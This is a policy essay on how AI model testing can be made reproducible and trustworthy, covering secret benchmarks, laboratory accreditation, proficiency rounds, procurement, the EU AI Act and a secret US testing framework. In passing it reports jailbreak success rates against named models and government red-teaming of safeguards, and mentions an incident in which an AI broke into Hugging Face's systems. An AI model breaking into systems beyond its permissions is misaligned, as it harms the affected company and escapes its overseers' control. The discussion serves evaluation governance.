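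Max Fenkell, who leads Scale's policy work, told FedScoop that the questions are kept private (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). He said models learn widely distributed tests, so a government needs questions that are new to the models. The risk of misuse is a second reason not to publish all 600 questions.

An outsider can therefore check whether the paper's conclusions follow from its figures, but not whether the answer key is right or whether the questions are as ambiguous as Scale believes. Scale both wrote the benchmark and ran the models, but a second laboratory with permission to handle the material could rerun a few models and have its own chemists mark a random sample of answers. It could publish the scores and the rate of disagreement without revealing any question.

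### Secret results

A developer that has five laboratories test its model and publishes only the best score will mislead readers, even if every laboratory did its work well. NIST avoids this in AITE by posting the results of every submitted system alongside the name of the organisation that submitted it (*AITE Overview*). Gray Swan, which keeps its questions private, has also promised to publish every result. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, reports that single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

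Sometimes a tester has good reason to withhold details, such as an attack that still works. It can usually publish the attack's success rate without describing the attack. If even the rate is sensitive, the tester can announce that the test took place, publish a hash of the results file and set a date for opening it. This would also address the fear that officials might alter CAISSI's findings, because an altered file would no longer match the hash, but only if somebody outside the government eventually saw the file.

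### One trusted tester or several

When only one organization can run a secret test, readers have to take its scores on trust, which reproducibility is supposed to make unnecessary. This is a fair criticism of PortBench. CAISI built the test, ran it and reported the scores, and its duties include comparing American models with those of adversaries. Its scores may well be right, but Z.ai can't repeat the test to challenge them.

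Testers can keep questions secret from developers while sharing them with other testers. Several laboratories could run the same secret questions on the same model and submit their scores before seeing anyone else's. Comparing the scores would measure reproducibility in the usual sense, even though the public never saw the questions. In 2025, NIST reported that CAISI had built private benchmarks with universities and other federal agencies, so more than one organization may already hold some of these question sets. For closed models, Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced testing agreements with both CAISI and the UK institute, which could let the two bodies compare results on the same model.

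Each additional keeper of the questions makes a leak more likely. If each has an independent 2% chance of leaking them in a year, the risk of a leak that year is 2% with one keeper and almost 10% with five. Enclaves can reduce this risk because they let a laboratory run the test without holding a readable copy of the questions.

When laboratories use the same questions, a mistake in those questions can affect all their results, so at least one tester should have a separate sealed set, as the UK institute did for GLM-5.2.

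The choice of keepers matters as much as their number. Five institutes from allied governments might satisfy a British buyer but not a Chinese developer. Two or three keepers with different interests, at least one outside government, would probably provide most of the benefit with a small risk of leaks. Accreditation, a formal check of a laboratory's competence, could help decide who qualifies.

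## What makes testers follow a voluntary standard, and who checks them?

Testers follow a voluntary standard when a customer, a law, a contract or an insurer gives them a reason to. In older fields of testing, accreditation bodies check whether laboratories are competent, proficiency tests compare the laboratories' results, and certification bodies check products and companies. AI testing has only parts of this system. Developers still run many of the tests on their own models, and the US government has kept its main framework for testing new models secret.

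### Accreditation and certification

Accreditation is a formal finding that a laboratory is competent to do particular tests. It is usually based on ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for testing and calibration laboratories that covers staff, equipment, impartiality, records, method validation and the uncertainty of results. An assessor visiting a laboratory that tests AI might pick an old score at random and ask for the prompts, the logs and the evidence that the grader worked.

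NIST runs an accreditation programme of this kind, the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), for public and private laboratories. A laboratory must apply, pay a fee, host a visit from assessors, correct any faults they find, and take part in proficiency tests. According to NIST, NVLAP opens a programme for a new field when somebody asks for one and shows a need, and each programme has its own test methods. NVLAP would therefore accredit a laboratory for something like measuring accuracy on a named benchmark by a named protocol, rather than for AI in general. If the benchmark went out of date within a year, the accreditation would too. Some accreditation bodies deal with such changes by granting a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory update its methods within a defined type of test.

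A certificate is a statement by an outside body that a product, a person or a company's procedures meet a standard. For AI, the best-known certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one. The auditor checks that the company has procedures for dealing with risk and follows them, so the certificate is little evidence that a model can withstand an attack.

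| Check | What it examines | Main standard | State for tests of language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | A laboratory's competence | ISO/IEC 17025 | No known NVLAP programme |
| Proficiency testing | A laboratory's results | ISO/IEC 17043, for the organiser | No known regular rounds |
| Certification of management | A company's procedures | ISO/IEC 42001 | Available |
| Certification of a product | One version of a system | One with agreed pass marks | No widely accepted standard for robustness |

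### A proficiency round

In a proficiency test, an organiser gives many laboratories the same thing to measure and grades their answers. ISO/IEC 17043 contains the requirements for organisers, which include guarding against laboratories that compare notes. A round for AI could work like this:

1. The organiser sends each laboratory the same model file, questions and written protocol.
2. Each laboratory runs the test as it would for a paying customer and submits its score before seeing anyone else's.
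3. The organiser compares the score with the assigned value, its best estimate of the right result. Suppose this is 80%, from repeated runs by an expert laboratory.
4. The organiser divides the difference by σ, the standard deviation it has set for the round. Here σ is 2 points.

A laboratory that reported 76% would get a z-score of

z = (76 − 80) / 2 = −2.

By the usual convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one beyond that range is a warning, and one of 3 or more in either direction requires action. The laboratory is exactly at the warning level. It should check its logs, which might show that a low token limit cut off some answers. It might also find nothing wrong, because about one competent laboratory in 22 will fall outside the range by chance. The chance of that happening two rounds in a row is about one in 500, so organisers treat repeated warnings much more seriously.

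The grade depends heavily on σ. The same laboratory would have a z-score of −4 if σ were 1 point, but would pass comfortably with −1 if σ were 4 points. As with a margin for agreement between two laboratories, it is better to base σ on the accuracy users need than on the current spread of results.

Without an expert laboratory, the organiser can use the participants' average as the assigned value, but the average is itself uncertain. For the robust averages that organisers typically use, the standard error is about 1.25σ/√p with p laboratories. A common rule is to ignore this error only if it is below 0.3σ, which takes at least 18 laboratories. The Network has ten members. If all ten took part, the standard error would be 0.79 points, and the organiser would have to add it to the calculation:

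z′ = (76 − 80) / √(2² + 0.79²) = −1.9.

The warning has disappeared, though the laboratory's score is the same. There may be enough laboratories elsewhere, since NIST counted more than 290 organisations in its AI consortium in March 2026. Many of them probably don't run tests, however.

An average can also be wrong. If most participants use a grader that rejects the correct answer "Mercury" because it accepts only the letter B, a laboratory with a better grader will get the warning. The organiser can catch this by also sending out stored answers that experts have already marked, and comparing each laboratory's grading with the experts' marks.

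According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), NIST's AITE service tests models rather than laboratories, so it doesn't fill this gap. The Network's 2024 mathematics test came closer to filling it, but the institutes finalized their scores after comparing code.

### How cryptography does it

All these checks already exist for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. The US standard, FIPS 140-3, sets security requirements for them. A company that wants its module validated hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module and sends a report to a validation programme run by NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Reviewers question the laboratory about anything unclear, then publish a certificate for that exact version. US federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive information, but the standard is voluntary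 for private companies.

The developer chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. Accreditation, review of each report, and tracking who owns the laboratory all reduce that risk. In 2025 NVLAP issued a bulletin clarifying what counts as a "first-party" laboratory, meaning one that belongs to the company whose product it tests.

Cryptography is easier to test than AI. An encryption algorithm has one correct output for a given key and message, so NIST can send a laboratory thousands of inputs and compare the outputs automatically. Biometrics testing, another NVLAP programme listed in NIST's *NVLAP General Application* (2026), is more like AI testing. A face-comparison system makes some false matches, and a laboratory has to estimate how often from a sample, as it would with a language model's errors.

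AI developers would also strain such a scheme more, because they release new versions every few months and each would need a new certificate. Even in cryptography, there aren't always enough laboratories to meet demand. NIST lists a 2026 bulletin that paused new applications for accreditation in cryptographic and security testing.

### Procurement

A large buyer can make a voluntary document matter by asking suppliers about it. In March 2026, CAISI signed an agreement with the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole federal government. The agreement concerns USAi, a platform where, according to GSA, government employees can try AI models before their agencies decide what to buy.

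NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announces plans for guidelines for assessing systems before agencies deploy them and tools for measuring performance afterwards. CAISI will also help choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real government work. GSA expects the two bodies to write checklists that other agencies can use.

Neither announcement mentions a pass mark or a duty for suppliers to follow a NIST guideline. But a checklist can still change what suppliers do. If an agency asks how many times a developer ran each question and who checked the grader, a supplier that never recorded this will look worse than a competitor that did. An agency could also require this information in the contract. Both approaches work only on companies that want to sell to the government, and an agency in a hurry can skip the checklist.

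### EU law that relies on standards

The EU AI Act has binding requirements but leaves most of the technical detail to standards. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it doesn't define that level in numbers. These systems must also cope with errors, faults, and attacks such as tampering with training data or feeding in misleading inputs.

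Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to fill this gap. Once the Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may use another method, but then it has to show that the method is good enough. A European Standard such as ETSI's EN 304 223 doesn't have this effect until the Commission publishes a reference to it for the Act.

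The advantage is larger for some biometric systems. A developer that fully applies harmonised standards may assess its own system. Otherwise, it must use a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved. For most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment, developers assess their own systems either way. National authorities can inspect the systems later.

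CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for the standards, which the Commission had requested in May 2023. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026. The first draft reached public enquiry that same month, but it covered quality management, not robustness. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, for most systems from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, largely because companies had no standards to follow.

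General-purpose models come under different rules. The Act requires developers of the most capable ones to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools", although few such protocols exist. Until there is a harmonised standard, developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. As the Network notes in its best practice document, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

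Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. Meta must still obey the Act but has to show its compliance in another way. A regulator can now ask companies that have signed whether their tests are reproducible. The regulator will have to decide which conditions may change between two tests and how close the results must be, and AI 800-2 and the Network's document don't settle either question.

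### The secret US testing framework

In the US, the government has mostly relied on agreements with developers. According to NIST, CAISI's testing agreements waive the terms of service so that its testers can try to break a model's safeguards. Without a waiver, a company could close a tester's account for these attacks. The agreements also provide for sharing results confidentially, which helps the developer fix problems but means outsiders can't check the results.

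President Trump ordered a broader arrangement on 2 June 2026, in Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models. The NSA's director uses the process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. NIST's director has only a consulting role.

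The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was ready. The framework covers models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the test metrics are also secret.

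The framework apparently remains unpublished. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on 10 September that the White House had not released it. The non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the group also wants to know which companies take part and what the framework's legal basis is. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

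There are good reasons to keep the questions in hacking tests secret, but they don't apply to the rules on who tests, how long testing takes and what happens after a bad result. In September, 28 organisations asked the president, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), to publish the framework's standards, requirements and structure while holding back sensitive parts. The signatories, who include the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argue that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

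Some critics doubt that the framework is voluntary. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner points to two events in June. On June 12, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a wider release. The law firm Ropes & Gray subtitled its client note on the order "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications". However, the order itself rules out any mandatory licence, and the lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), calls the voluntary framework a workable starting point.

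The export controls came seven weeks before the framework was finished, so they can't have been a penalty for refusing to join it. But they showed developers what the government could do to a model it was worried about, and OpenAI knew about them when it agreed to the request. A company in that position has a strong reason to cooperate, regardless of the order's wording on licences. If the rules were public, the company could at least tell which requests they covered.

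### Insurance and liability

An insurer can charge less to a company that follows a standard. Suppose the insurer expects a 2% chance each year that an AI agent will cause a $5 million loss. It then has to charge $100,000 a year plus its costs. If agents that pass a certain test cause such losses half as often, it can charge $50,000 less. But AI agents have a short history of claims, so insurers have little evidence that any test predicts losses.

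Some insurers are therefore limiting their cover. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes policy wording for many American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, instead links insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard, AIUC-1.

Liability gives even uninsured companies a reason to follow a standard, because they may have to convince a court that they took reasonable care. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its AI broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". In such a case, a lawyer could ask whether the company had followed NIST's practices for incidents during training and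 testing.

Following a standard is useful evidence in court but rarely a complete defence. In the 1932 American case of the tugboat T.J. Hooper, an appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, even though few other owners supplied them. A court could similarly decide that the whole AI industry tests too little.

### Arguments for keeping standards voluntary

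Supporters of voluntary standards argue that AI changes too fast for law. In the hijacking tests of January 2025, for example, new attacks worked far more often than the published ones. If a law had named the published attacks as its test, a vulnerable agent would have passed. NIST can replace an outdated list without asking a legislature. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, made a similar point when he said that an earlier House task force's AI proposals had been "rendered obsolete".

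But voluntary documents can also take a long time to draft, as NIST's attack taxonomy and AI 800-1 did. The EU had passed the Act and companies were waiting for the standards, so the delay in Europe isn't evidence that law is slow.

Expertise is a better argument for voluntary standards. The people who know how a model behaves under test mostly work for developers and specialist testing firms, and they are more willing to share what they know when a mistake in a draft won't become a legal duty. A voluntary standard can also recommend a promising but unproven method, because testers can drop it if it turns out badly.

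### Arguments against relying on them

Companies can choose which parts of a voluntary standard to follow, and can change their methods when it suits them. Their published scores on SWE-bench Verified, for example, were produced in different ways. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems and later models on all of them, while OpenAI used a smaller subset. Anthropic averaged five runs for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25 for Opus 4.6, and turned on reasoning for Opus 4.6. Google averaged ten runs for Gemini 3. Each choice may have had a sensible reason, but readers still compared the scores as if they came from the same test.

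A second problem is that the company deciding how much to test suffers only part of the harm from a mistake. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks, because unsafe decisions harm the public. A better guideline can't easily solve this problem, because a company in a hurry can still ignore it.

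The industry's expertise also gives it influence. BGR reports that Trump refused to sign an earlier draft of the June order hours before the planned ceremony, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, and that the final version was weaker. In August the White House let companies review a safety framework that the public could not see, as the title of SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) indicates. Both examples concern White House policy, whereas NIST usually publishes its drafts and takes comments from anyone. That makes influence easier to spot, although a large company can still write more comments than a small charity.

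Vague wording is common in voluntary agreements. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. They promised "robust internal controls", independent audits and a board-level committee to review reports on the controls. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The commitment's requirements for assessments are also broad, so auditors have little specific to check against. Compulsory rules can be just as vague, as with the "appropriate level" of robustness that Article 15 requires.

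Politics can also shape a standard's content. The clearest case is the White House's instruction to remove three topics from the AI RMF. CAISI's informal reporting to the White House, also covered in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), raises a related concern. Legislatures are political too, but they need a vote to change a law, whereas an administration can have a NIST guideline rewritten without one. ISO/IEC standards are better protected because no single government controls the committee that writes them.

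Several of these objections are about whether companies test and publish at all, while the arguments from speed and expertise are about how they test. A law could therefore require developers to have certain tests done and publish the results, but leave the prompts, attack suites and statistics to a standard that experts revise every few months. The EU has tried something close to this, and its experience suggests that the standard should be ready before the requirement takes effect, or that the law should name a temporary method.

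### Shared methods and third-party test runners

Developers could solve part of the problem themselves by agreeing on one method for each public benchmark. They would jointly choose the questions, the tools, the number of runs and the reasoning effort, then publish a joint report with scores for their current and older models. This would cost little and could start before any new organisation exists. But they would still be testing their own models, and they might settle on methods that make all their models look good.

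A more ambitious proposal is for independent organisations to run all the tests whose scores developers publish at a launch. A developer would give the tester access to the model at least a week before release and say which tests it wanted. The tester would commit in advance to publishing the results on launch day. If the developer believed its model worked best with its own scaffold, the tester could report one score with that scaffold and another with the standard one. Developers could also hand over their private tests, so the tester could run them on competitors' models without revealing the questions.

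The tester would have to confirm that the model it received was the same one the public got. Under the proposal, developers, governments and donors would fund non-profit testers. No funder would contribute so much that a tester would have to close if that funder left, and no developer would sit on a tester's board. These safeguards are stronger than those in cryptography, where each company pays the laboratory that tests its product. A developer could still choose the tests it expects to do well on, so the tester should add a few of its own to every order.

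Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars since 1997, is an encouraging precedent. Car makers at first complained that the tests were so severe that no car could get the top rating. Volvo earned it five months later, and manufacturers now take part because good ratings sell cars. Euro NCAP has also revised its tests many times and tells buyers not to compare ratings from different periods. AI testers could copy both practices.

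Crash testers don't need a car maker's cooperation, however, because they can buy the car. An AI tester can buy access to a model only after its release, and needs the developer's permission to test it earlier or with its safeguards off. Developers who benefit from choosing their own methods have little reason to be the first to give that permission. One company might do so to stand out as the most open, which would make the others' refusals more noticeable. If none does, a large buyer such as GSA could refuse to sign contracts for models that no independent tester has examined.
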